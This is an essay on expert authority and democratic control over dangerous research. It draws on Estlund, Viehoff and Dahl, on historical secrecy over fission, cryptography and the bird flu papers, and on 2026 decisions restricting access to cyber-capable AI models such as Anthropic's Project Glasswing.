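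Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, argues that Estlund's objection does not block every form of epistocracy and that Estlund overlooks some plausible ones. He gives a separate reason to reject the third step. Who decides can affect which options are available, and a mediocre choice among good options may be better than the best choice among bad ones.

Experts can know more than everyone else and still be the wrong people to decide, even if we care only about the result, because others may have better options. Suppose a laboratory can either publish a method of attacking computers, which would lead to 800 deaths, or keep it secret, which would lead to 500 because others will rediscover it. Its experts correctly choose secrecy. But a parliament could also pay hospitals to replace their vulnerable computers before anyone publishes the method. If it did this perfectly, 200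 people would die. Even if it did this badly, 300 would die rather than 500. In other cases the laboratory will have the better options because it can act in an afternoon.

### Recognising an expert

Some philosophers doubt that Estlund can draw a principled line between qualified and unqualified views. In *Authority and Expertise*, Viehoff (2016) argues against epistocracy without relying on such a line. He first distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. One is that we have a duty to obey experts because they are experts. The other is that experts should hold offices whose authority has some other source, such as a constitution. For example, people obey a judge because she holds the office, though they may also want judges to be learned.

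Viehoff thinks the best argument for a duty to obey experts is that obeying them helps us do what we ought to do anyway. Suppose a passenger on an aeroplane has a heart attack. A doctor on board cannot give the treatment herself, but she can tell another passenger how to do it. The second passenger already has a duty to help save a life if he can do so without much sacrifice, and following the doctor's orders is the best way to do that, so he ought to follow them.

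This only works if people can tell who the expert is. Imagine a minister who must decide whether to ban a paper. On her own she would be right 60% of the time. One of her two advisers is an expert who is right 90% of the time, and the other is an impostor who is right 30% of the time. If she can't tell them apart and picks one at random, she will be right

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

of the time, so she gains nothing by obeying an adviser. If she can pick the expert 80% of the time, she will be right 78% of the time. The expert's knowledge gives her a reason to obey only if she is good enough at recognising it.

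People can often recognise technical experts without sharing their skills. A minister who couldn't attack a computer network can still see that a tester's attack worked. Moral expertise is harder to recognise, because we have only our own moral views to check it against. A person who fears catastrophe above all will think cautious advisers have the better record, while a person who fears concentrated power will prefer advisers who favoured openness. Each may find someone with better judgement than their own, but they will find different people. Political authority has to bind nearly everyone in a country at once, so basing it on moral expertise would require them to agree on the same expert.

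Viehoff considers whether people could benefit from experts without recognising their expertise. Small children do this when they obey their parents just for being their parents. He doubts it would work for long in politics. Whatever mark people used to identify their rulers, ambitious people would have a reason to acquire it without the expertise, and the public would be unable to tell. A senior job at a famous AI laboratory could easily become such a mark.

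Viehoff acknowledges that his argument depends on facts about modern societies, above all their moral disagreement. It would have less force in a country where almost everybody had the same values. The argument also allows experts a large role in government. Viehoff finds no good argument that experts deserve an office, since a prize or a framed letter would honour them just as well. But voters and legislators have some reason to prefer reliable people, even when the public can't judge who is reliable. A parliament may therefore staff its research agency with specialists. Their orders would be binding because of the law that created the agency, so a less able successor would have the same authority.

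### Dahl on guardianship

The political scientist Robert Dahl wrote as early as 1953 that democratic processes "do not operate effectively with respect to atomic energy policy", according to Arms Control Wonk (2016). He returned to the subject in his 1985 book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, which he adapted for a lecture in Chile, *Las armas nucleares* (Dahl, 1985). He used "guardianship" to mean rule by a minority held to be specially qualified. He thought nuclear weapons were probably the best case for it, because few subjects are as complicated and none has consequences as great.

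Dahl held that guardians would need moral understanding, technical knowledge, and virtue, by which he meant the will and the ability to pursue the public good. He found no reason to think that the small circle who made American nuclear policy had unusual moral understanding. They had to decide whether a country may risk a nuclear war to prevent one, which targets it may hit, and when surrender is better than fighting on. Skill with missiles does not help answer these questions, and Dahl suspected that technical training might even dull people's moral sense.

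He also doubted the technical judgement of specialists outside their narrow fields. The United States had put several independently aimed warheads on each missile. Critics, relying mostly on common sense, predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same, and it did, which made arms control harder. As late as 1982, the American centre that would warn of an attack had no reliable emergency power supply.

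These examples show that experts make mistakes, but not that other people would have made fewer. Dahl also cites a review by J. Scott Armstrong, who found that expertise did little to improve forecasts in many fields. That is better evidence, but it only concerns forecasting. Finding out whether an AI model can break into a network today is a different task, and a specialist is plainly better at it than a randomly chosen voter.

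Dahl's strongest argument is about risk. He describes an experiment in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One programme would save 200 of them. Another had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Both would save 200 people on average, and most people chose the first. When they described the same programmes in different words, most people chose the second, and sophisticated respondents changed their minds as often as naive ones. So expertise did not make people more consistent, and the choice had no single correct answer.

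Dahl then asks his audience to choose between two nuclear strategies. The first offers a substantial chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but if war came, almost everyone in the United States would die. The second is much less likely to prevent war, but a war would kill perhaps a quarter of the population. He says there can be no expert answer to this.

### The two reviewers

Choices about publishing AI research can have the same form. Suppose that publishing a result would save 1,000 lives, perhaps by speeding up medical research, but carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected loss is 100 lives. Two reviewers agree on all these numbers. One recommends publication because it would save a net 900 lives on average. The other refuses to accept any man-made risk of mass death above 1 in 100,000, and this risk is ten times that.

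They could ask for more research into the danger, which would sometimes help. The table shows what each would recommend if the estimate changed.

| Chance of a million deaths | Expected deaths | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | Withhold | Withhold |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | Publish | Withhold |
| 1 in 200,000 | 5 | Publish | Publish |

The first reviewer would stop recommending publication if the risk rose above 1 in 1,000, the point at which expected deaths equal the lives saved. The second would start recommending it if the risk fell to 1 in 100,000. Better estimates can end the dispute if they put the risk outside this range. Within it, more technical expertise won't settle the dispute, because the reviewers disagree about which risks people may impose on others.

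The two reviewers can still argue about it. The first has to explain why she would accept a small chance of a million deaths even if publication saved only 101 lives. The second has to explain why he would allow twenty papers that each carry a 1 in 200,000 risk, although together they are about as dangerous as the one he refused. A philosopher could point out both problems, and one of the reviewers might change position.

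There may still be a right answer in this example. Estlund would say there probably is, and that one of the reviewers may know it. But a patient whose hospital might be attacked could reasonably side with either reviewer, and understanding computer networks doesn't give either of them the right to decide for her.

A reviewer's values may be hard to see in practice. If the second reviewer reports only that the paper is "too dangerous to publish", a minister may take this for a technical finding. If he reported the estimate of 1 in 10,000 separately from his limit of 1 in 100,000, she could keep the estimate and choose a different limit. Specialists can supply the estimate, but a parliament can debate the limit without training in computer science.

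### Delegating and surrendering

Dahl did not object to employing experts, but he wanted the people who give them a task to be able to take it back. Under guardianship, he argued, the public gives up its authority instead of delegating it, and can recover it only by revolution. Abuse of delegated power is also a serious problem, but a democracy can at least dismiss the officials responsible.

Citizens can also lose control to experts without choosing to. In passages from his book quoted by Foreign Policy In Focus, Dahl supposes that most citizens know too little even to set the terms on which experts act for them. They may go on voting, but they will live under "a de facto regime of guardianship". He believed this had already happened with nuclear weapons.

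Landa and Pevnick (2019) are more optimistic. They argue that a well-functioning representative democracy itself puts more competent people in power, and does so in a way that avoids Estlund's objections about disagreement and hidden bias. If they are right, voters don't have to choose between democracy and expertise, because they can have capable rulers and still be able to remove them. But this argument depends on democracy functioning well, and voters can hardly judge how well a representative has supervised an AI laboratory if they don't know what the laboratory has been doing.

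A research agency whose powers expire after two years unless parliament renews them would be a case of delegation, provided parliament learns enough to decide whether to renew them. If members of parliament understand so little that they approve whatever the agency asks for, they can still legally refuse but are unlikely to. The public never gave this task to an AI company that decides by itself what everyone else may know, so the public has nothing to take back, though a legislature could still regulate the company.

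### Which restrictions need authority

Estlund defines authority as the moral power to require or forbid other people's actions by commanding them. Silence, refusal of access and prohibition involve this power to very different degrees, so the expert/boss fallacy applies more to some of them than to others.

A researcher who doesn't publish a dangerous method isn't giving anyone orders, so she doesn't have to prove her expertise to keep quiet. If her silence leaves a hospital unprotected against an attack, the hospital can complain that she failed to help, but that complaint would be just as strong if she had no expertise and had found the method by accident.

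Publishing a method doesn't command anyone either. A company that says "our tests show that this model is safe, so we may release it" is not claiming authority in Estlund's sense, but it makes a similar leap from what it knows to what risks it may impose on other people. The first reviewer would make the same leap if she published the paper on her own.

Refusing access lies between silence and prohibition. A company that keeps its model weights to itself can appeal to its property rights without claiming to be wise. A customer who accepts its terms has consented to them, much like the doctor's patient. But the refusal becomes more like a command as customers have fewer alternatives. Suppose three companies own the only models that can find a certain kind of software flaw, and all three make researchers promise not to study how the models work. A security researcher can decline, but then she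 can't do her job. Her consent still has some weight because nobody has threatened her, but it is weak support for a rule that in effect governs her whole profession. If the companies defend the rule by saying that they understand the danger best, they are relying on the expert/boss inference.

The fallacy of inferring authority from expertise matters most when experts prohibit publication. Anyone who forbids other people to publish their own discoveries claims authority over them, and being right about the danger does not confer that authority. Government scientists need legal authority to impose such a ban, however much they know.

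Suppose fifty leading scientists agree not to publish work on a certain method. The agreement binds only them, so a colleague who didn't sign may still publish. If they also edit the main journals and reject her paper, they deny her those journals' readers, although she can post it online. If they persuade the government to fine her for publishing, the restriction becomes a prohibition. Their opinion of the danger may have been equally sound in all three cases, but they need a much stronger justification for the prohibition than for their own agreement.

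### Emergencies

The hardest objection is that some dangers are too great or too urgent for a public decision. Suppose a security researcher learns on a Friday, when parliament is not sitting, that a paper due out on Monday describes a way to shut down hospital computers across a continent. It seems perverse to let the paper appear only because nobody has the authority to stop it.

The engineer who noticed her neighbour's unsafe balcony may not nail his door shut, but she may grab his arm if he is about to step onto the balcony. A plumber who had spotted the crack could do the same. Either may act because someone is about to get badly hurt and nobody with authority can intervene in time, but neither gains any say over what the neighbour does with his balcony next week. The security researcher can likewise ask the journal to wait, and the editor would be right to agree.

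The doctor in Viehoff's example has similarly limited authority. She can tell the passenger how to save a life, but she has no special standing to tell him whether he must. Viehoff also mentions a case in which citizens have decided democratically that everybody must help limit the spread of a disease. The government's chief scientist may have authority over how to do it, because the public has already chosen the goal. A computer security expert could have the same role after a parliament had decided which risks from AI research it would accept.

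High stakes alone add less to the case for expert rule than one might expect. According to Jay, Estlund's theory is concerned with war, famine, economic or political collapse, epidemic and genocide, yet Estlund still rules out an epistocracy that would make better decisions, because the people subject to it could not all accept it. Higher stakes also make an expert's mistakes more harmful and give everyone else more reason to want a say.

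This position becomes hard to hold when the consequences are bad enough. If a vote were certain to kill a million people and a few scientists could prevent the deaths by ignoring the result, many of us would want them to. Brennan suggests that at some point it may be better to reach a just outcome by unjust means, and Estlund himself says that democratic authority has limits. So the objection can succeed in principle.

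Supporters of emergency powers for experts would have to show, in each case, that waiting for a public decision would do more harm than the experts' own mistakes. They would also have to show that people with very different outlooks could accept the evidence of danger and the choice of experts. The experts would have to be working toward a goal that these people share, such as keeping hospitals running, because urgency doesn't make the two reviewers' dispute any easier to settle. A milder step, such as a short delay, would have to be insufficient. Somebody other than the experts would have to be able to end their powers, since experts who decide for themselves when an emergency is over are guardians in Dahl's sense.

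Few papers would meet these conditions. In the hospital case, postponing publication for 30 days would give an elected government time to decide. The urgency justifies that delay but not a permanent ban, and if the experts could renew the delay every month without asking anyone, it could easily become permanent.

Legislators can also prepare for emergencies they can foresee. Models' cyber abilities are improving quickly, so a parliament can expect urgent decisions about dangerous models even if it can't predict when they will come. It could settle beforehand who may order a delay, for how long, and who reviews the order. If it has had years to do this and hasn't, it is partly to blame for the lack of time.

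Some of the urgency may come from how people have chosen to handle a technology. In *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box*, van Buuren distinguishes the limits that nuclear weapons themselves place on democracy from those that follow from assumptions about what nuclear strategy requires. She concludes that changing the strategy can reduce the conflict between nuclear weapons and democracy but not remove it. In AI, a criminal who has already found a method creates real urgency, while an executive who has announced a release date creates urgency he can remove by moving the date.

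Emergency powers may also weaken the legislature that is supposed to take over afterwards. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that the scholar Elaine Scarry admires how Congress conducted itself in America's five declared wars. She believes that Congress was "in effect, infantilized" when atomic weapons removed its power to decide on war, and that it would recover if it regained that power. Congress may have declined for many other reasons, so her comparison is weak evidence that atomic weapons were the cause. But if she is even partly right, legislators who never have to decide about dangerous research will have little reason to learn about it, and their ignorance will then seem a good reason to leave the decisions to experts.

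## What happened when other dangerous sciences were restricted?

Scientists in other fields have also made discoveries that could help people do serious harm. Physicists faced this problem with nuclear fission in 1939, computer scientists with encryption in the 1970s, and virologists with bird flu in 2011. Each time, somebody tried to keep results from the public. For each attempt, we can ask who decided, how much the public knew, whether the results stayed secret, and what was lost by hiding them.

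### The physicists' silence on fission

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus gives off energy. If it also gives off neutrons, these can split further nuclei in a chain reaction, which could drive a power station or a bomb. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reconstructs his response from the participants' papers and interviews. In 1935 Szilard proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction would not work and found scientific secrecy alien. They also suspected that he wanted money, because he had patented his ideas.

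Szilard was in New York when he heard of the discovery of fission in January 1939. He urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on it secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious. Fermi wanted to play down the possibility of a chain reaction, which he thought unlikely, while Szilard wanted to assume that one would happen and take precautions.

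By mid-March the Columbia physicists and a group in Paris under Frédéric Joliot had each found that fission releases neutrons. The Columbia group had already sent its papers to be published when Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to withhold them. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's wish in a vote of three people because "after all this is a democracy".

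Szilard and his friends then proposed restricting access to the research. Physicists would still submit papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Prominent British physicists promised their support. Niels Bohr went along with the plan, though he doubted that fission could produce a devastating explosion and thought the subject was already public.

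Joliot's group refused. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb, attributes the refusal to a single published letter, but Weart found several reasons. The French doubted that everyone would keep to an unprecedented pact which, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the fringes of physics at Columbia. They thought they might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power if others published first. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. An American news service had also wrongly reported that a team in Washington had announced the French group's main result first.

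On 22 April 1939 the French published their estimate that each fission releases three to four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper persuaded many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in both Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it. One group's refusal was enough to defeat the plan to withhold such results, much as the unilateralist's curse predicts, although the French had sensible doubts about whether their rivals would stay silent and were not simply overoptimistic about the danger. Weart says the effort "failed disastrously", which seems too strong, since the paper alerted the British as well as the Germans, and Germany never built a bomb.

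The second attempt went better. After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly kept publishing. Szilard asked the American government's uranium committee to do something about secrecy. In April 1940, an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves as much as they thought necessary.

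American physicists began restricting their own publications on fission in the summer of 1940. Two physicists at Berkeley had published a first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection with weapons, and colleagues as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, who sat on a National Research Council committee, wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and asked them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee let harmless papers through and circulated the others to a limited number of scientists. He expected to publish these later with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit. Within weeks the physicists controlled all American publication on fission, with no government participation.

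Some secrets were kept when it mattered. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs hardly any neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the figure, but he withheld it when George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia group, asked. German scientists later measured carbon themselves, got the wrong answer, and turned to a rare form of hydrogen they could never obtain in sufficient quantity. Weart thinks publishing the American figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. This is speculative, because a reactor alone would not have given Germany a bomb, but withholding the figure did deny Germany a useful measurement.

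Secrecy also kept the figure for carbon from friendly scientists, and the British too regarded carbon as an unlikely choice. Lew Kowarski, a member of the French group, recalled in an interview for the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *World War II* that before the war he and Fermi had "a kind of collaboration by publication", in which each used the other's results. TIME reported that so little new research remained open that the *Physical Review*, the main American physics journal, went from two issues a month to one. Szilard worried that secrecy would hurt younger physicists, who needed publications to make their names, and suggested paying them extra.

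According to *Nuclear Fission* (1986), it was common knowledge in 1939 that a terribly destructive bomb had come closer, though few people thought deeply about the consequences. But neither the public nor its representatives took part in Breit's decisions. His committee needed little authority to make them, because editors and authors cooperated voluntarily.

The episode is also a warning about choosing experts by reputation. Fermi and Bohr, who had Nobel prizes, doubted that a bomb was likely, and Szilard, who had no job, correctly disagreed. An official who asked the most eminent physicists in early 1939 whether fission research needed secrecy would have heard that it didn't.

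### Secret from birth

The government took over the bomb project during the war, and the military began ordering scientists to keep their work secret. Spies, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, still passed details of the design to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the Nagasaki bomb in August 1949.

American law on what outsiders could publish was unclear at first. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes some authors who submitted a book about fission to a publisher in early 1946. They insisted that any physicist could work out its contents from Smyth's government-published history and other recent literature. Wartime censorship of the press had been voluntary, so it was hard to say whether the book was legal.

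In August 1946, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which set up a civilian Atomic Energy Commission and made "restricted data" a legal category. This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power, except what the Commission decided was safe to publish. Restricted data was secret as soon as it existed, without an official having to classify it, even if a private citizen had worked it out without ever seeing a government paper. People therefore came to call it "born secret". Anyone who passed it on in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

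The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was an outright prohibition, but an elected legislature had enacted it, so it had a stronger claim to authority than any committee of physicists. The public could read the law and campaign to change it, but they could not judge how well the Atomic Energy Commission applied it because they could not see what it withheld. The Act also ended the wartime nuclear partnership with Britain, which built its own bomb and tested it in 1952.

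The main test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article, and the government went to court to stop it. Judge Robert Warren reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage the freedom of the press, but wrongly letting it publish "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". In March he ordered the magazine not to publish.

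His argument held only if silence would keep the information from people who wanted it, which was doubtful here. During the lawsuit, a researcher found reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of a library at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake. In September a Madison newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who studied the bomb as a hobby, which contained much of the information in Morland's article. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue.

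The government delayed publication by about six months and made an obscure article famous. It also made a fair public argument difficult, because the magazine's editors refused security clearances and so could not read some of the documents in their own case. The government dropped the case before the appeals court ruled, so no higher court decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

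No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with the article's help, but that does not show that publishing such secrets is always harmless. A state that wants a hydrogen bomb first needs an ordinary atomic bomb, fissionable material and a large weapons industry, and a magazine article provides none of these.

### Democracy and the bomb

Dahl's 1953 essay, *Atomic Energy and the Democratic Process*, appeared amid reports that the Soviet Union had tested a hydrogen bomb. He thought it "scarcely debatable" that democratic processes were not working effectively for atomic policy. In the extracts in Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016), he argues that secrecy had left a few people to make decisions that affected enormous numbers. He also thought that, even without secrecy, atomic energy presented choices beyond wide popular understanding and control.

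A government can remedy secrecy by releasing documents, but voters may still not understand them. Secrecy and poor understanding also make each other worse, because people have little reason to study a policy when most of the facts are hidden. Dahl allowed that elite control of atomic energy might be only a healthy democracy's temporary adjustment to something new, but he suspected that atomic energy belonged to a growing class of subjects that democratic processes handled badly.

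In more recent work on the same problem, van Buuren distinguishes three ways people can control a decision: through elected representatives, through organisations such as parties and unions, and by taking part directly. Nuclear states leave the decision to use the weapons to one leader, with at most a few other officials as a check, which rules out control through organisations or direct participation. Van Buuren argues that the usual defence of this arrangement, that a country under attack has only minutes to respond, applies only to retaliation. In 1985 the United States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first if the Soviet Union attacked Europe.

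She also considers much of the secrecy avoidable. *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* says that France and the United States publish the number of warheads they have, while other nuclear states do not and Israel does not formally acknowledge its arsenal. The French and American figures suggest that a country can disclose this much and still deter its enemies. Her most serious example of harm is French nuclear testing in Polynesia, where she says secrecy made it easier to poison thousands of civilians with radiation. France could have told the islanders how much radiation had reached them without revealing how to build a bomb.

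Even under complete openness, people outside the countries making a decision could have no say in it. Van Buuren calculates that if every American and every Russian could vote on a nuclear war between their countries, only about 6% of humanity would have a say in ending civilisation.

### The codebreakers and the universities

For decades after the Second World War, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, had little competition in American research on codes. That changed in 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who have never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others can overhear. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) devised RSA, a practical system that used the same approach. Such methods can hide a spy's messages from the NSA as well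 as protect a bank transfer.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which published much of this research, warning that presenting cryptography papers at international meetings might break arms export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. That October, Hellman presented two students' work at a conference himself because Stanford University's lawyer thought the students would be more exposed if the government prosecuted. The next year the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, including George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted both orders within months, after protests.

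In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel undermined the legal threat by advising that it would be unconstitutional to use the export rules to stop scientists from publishing their ideas about cryptography. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then argued his case in public and asked the universities to help find a compromise.

The American Council on Education, which represents universities, brought together a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's chief lawyer. In 1981 the group proposed a trial of voluntary review, in which researchers could send manuscripts to the NSA before publication and would be free to refuse any changes it requested. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary review was unjustified. Some researchers took part, and open research on cryptography continued to grow into an ordinary academic subject.

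The NSA, a public body, first tried to decide by itself what cryptographers could publish, and later asked for their cooperation instead. It was expert in codebreaking but also had an interest in other people's codes being weak, the kind of bias Estlund had in mind. Its fears were reasonable, because criminals and foreign governments did adopt strong encryption. But the agency was poorly placed to judge what private encryption would be worth to shops, banks and their customers, who had no part in the early disputes.

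In 1997 Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, disclosed that its staff had discovered public-key cryptography before academic researchers did. James Ellis had the general idea by 1970, and Clifford Cocks found a system essentially the same as RSA in 1973. Nobody leaked the work, but the MIT team behind RSA reinvented Cocks's system about four years later. Secrecy could protect GCHQ's advantage until then, but for the next twenty years it hid only who had been first.

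Controls on encryption software lasted longer than the dispute over papers. Through most of the 1990s, American companies had to weaken many of the products they sold abroad, under rules meant to help codebreakers. The government relaxed the rules in 2000, but in 2015 researchers found that an attacker could still expose ordinary users by tricking many websites into using the old, weak encryption.

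### The bird flu papers

H5N1 bird flu rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the virus to spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The American government had funded both teams. The scientists wanted to know whether the virus could start a human pandemic and which mutations to look for in viruses from wild birds.

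The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, reviewed the papers for the American government. In December 2011 it recommended that *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let a reader repeat the work. The board could only advise, but the journals were willing to cooperate if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them.

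The government had no such system and could not build one quickly. Someone would have had to choose recipients in many countries and stop them from passing the details on, without breaking the laws on public records and exports. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended mostly by flu researchers, favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the advisory board reviewed revised versions and this time supported publishing Kawaoka's unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared by the end of June.

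The board had some reason to change its mind, because the revised papers explained more clearly that the ferrets had not died after catching the altered virus through the air, and officials had described new benefits for monitoring outbreaks. But one of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to favour publication. The split vote is also consistent with people having the same facts but disagreeing about how much risk to accept.

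This dispute was handled more openly than the work on the bomb or codebreaking. Newspapers reported the board's advice and its reasons, and Fouchier had described his results at a conference before the board made any recommendation. Publicity let outsiders argue about the decision, but it also revealed that an airborne version of the virus was possible. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this kind of work in January 2012, at first for 60 days, and did not resume for a year. The pause delayed their research but gave governments a chance to write rules. Nobody is known to have misused the papers since, but this is only weak evidence that publishing them was safe, because such an attack would be rare anyway.

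### What carries over to AI

The nuclear precedent has attracted by far the most attention. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from it. AI executives use the comparison too. According to a September 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article, which the Azerbaijani outlet Minval published in Russian, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei has likened himself to Szilard, and OpenAI's Sam Altman often refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

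The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that admirers of the nuclear system give it too much credit. In 1963 President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 states might have the bomb within a decade, and today only nine do. But South Korea and Taiwan gave up their programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland because of the expense. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan were determined to build the bomb and did. On this account, secrecy about how the weapons work had little to do with their slow spread. Many states could have learned the physics, but getting the material and withstanding the pressure were harder.

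How much a secret is worth therefore depends on what else a person needs in order to use it.

| Dangerous thing | What a user needs besides the knowledge | Can officials count or guard it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | Enriched uranium or plutonium, and heavy industry | Yes, fairly well |
| Strong encryption | An ordinary computer | No |
| Altered virus | A sample, a laboratory and practical skill | Partly |
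| AI model with public weights | Enough computer chips to run it | Large stocks of chips, but not copies of the weights |

Inspectors can discover a theft of uranium by weighing what is left, but a company whose model weights are copied still has the original file and may notice nothing. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of the *Foreign Affairs* article, adds that people can also adapt a copied model, so the version in use may no longer be the one its maker tested.

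Chips are the closest thing AI has to uranium. Both versions of the article mention a treaty proposed by Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Google DeepMind, under which only states with adequate domestic regulation could have powerful chips. This could slow the training of new frontier models, which takes enormous numbers of chips. It would do much less to limit the use of models whose weights are already public, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. It also would not stop anyone from reading research papers.

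The other major difference is who holds the secrets. States built the bomb and still control it, while private companies build most AI. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026) compares the American president, who can order a nuclear attack alone, with the heads of AI companies, who can release a dangerous model. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, and officers may refuse an unlawful order, whereas AI executives answer to investors. Some elected officials knew the nuclear secrets that the state kept from its citizens, but an AI company can keep its secrets from the government too.

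Companies also need to sell what they make. War on the Rocks contrasts the military custody of nuclear weapons with a business that depends on distributing its product as widely as possible. This makes AI harder to contain, but AI companies can already limit risky abilities to selected users, which the American government could not do with two flu papers in 2012.

Some critics would stop using the nuclear comparison to guide policy. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that the comparison inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) conclude from nuclear history that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

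No single precedent fits all of AI. A new training method is most like a discovery in cryptography, because it needs no rare material and someone else will probably find it within a few years. A model that could help alter a virus raises the same problem as the flu papers, since its user would still need a laboratory and skill. Only a few companies can build frontier models, just as few groups could do the crucial fission experiments in 1939. Those companies could in principle agree to hold something back, as Breit's physicists did, but one refusal could again defeat the agreement.

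The companies also have much the same reasons to refuse as Joliot had, including doubts about their rivals and the need for money. The physicists overcame such doubts only when German troops were overrunning France and they all feared the same enemy. Breit could offer an author later publication under the original date, which protected his claim to being first. That would do little for a company, because customers it loses during a delay may not come back.

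## Who decided when frontier models were restricted in 2026?

Between April and October 2026, two AI companies and one member of the American cabinet decided who could use the models best at breaking into computers. We can compare their decisions on four points: whether they published their reasons, whether they stated criteria an outsider could check, whether anyone they refused could appeal, and whether the people affected had a representative.

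### Project Glasswing

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, perhaps to people who would not use them carefully, and wanted defenders to repair their software first. It also lacked safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs, and hoped to offer similar models widely once it had them.

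In the meantime, Anthropic gave the model to organisations it chose. The eleven launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them in its announcement. It promised up to $100 million of free use, after which participants would pay.

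Anthropic was open about its reasons. For flaws that nobody had fixed yet, it even published a hash, a short code computed from a hidden text about them. Once Anthropic releases the text, anyone can recompute the code and confirm that the company has not altered its claim.

Anthropic was much vaguer about how it had picked its partners. Maintainers of open-source software could apply for access, but the announcement did not explain how Anthropic had chosen among the thousands of other organisations that maintain critical software.

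On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) came closer to stating a criterion: a successful attack on any participant's code could be catastrophic, and for most participants Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to protect many people quickly, because a repaired browser also protects users who have no connection to Anthropic. But a hospital that serves 200,000 people would fall far short of that figure, and would have to hope that its suppliers were included.

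Anthropic acknowledged that power, water and healthcare had not been well represented in its first group. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access. The program then had about 200 participants. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools, so if the number is 200,000, about one in a thousand had access.

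The software developer Simon Willison, who was not a partner, wrote that he could live with the restriction. He found the risks credible and thought it reasonable to give trusted teams extra time. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* raised the concern that the arrangement centralised power, and quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's remark that a private company now had powerful ways to attack almost every well-known software project. Both could be right, since the restriction could reduce harm and still concentrate power.

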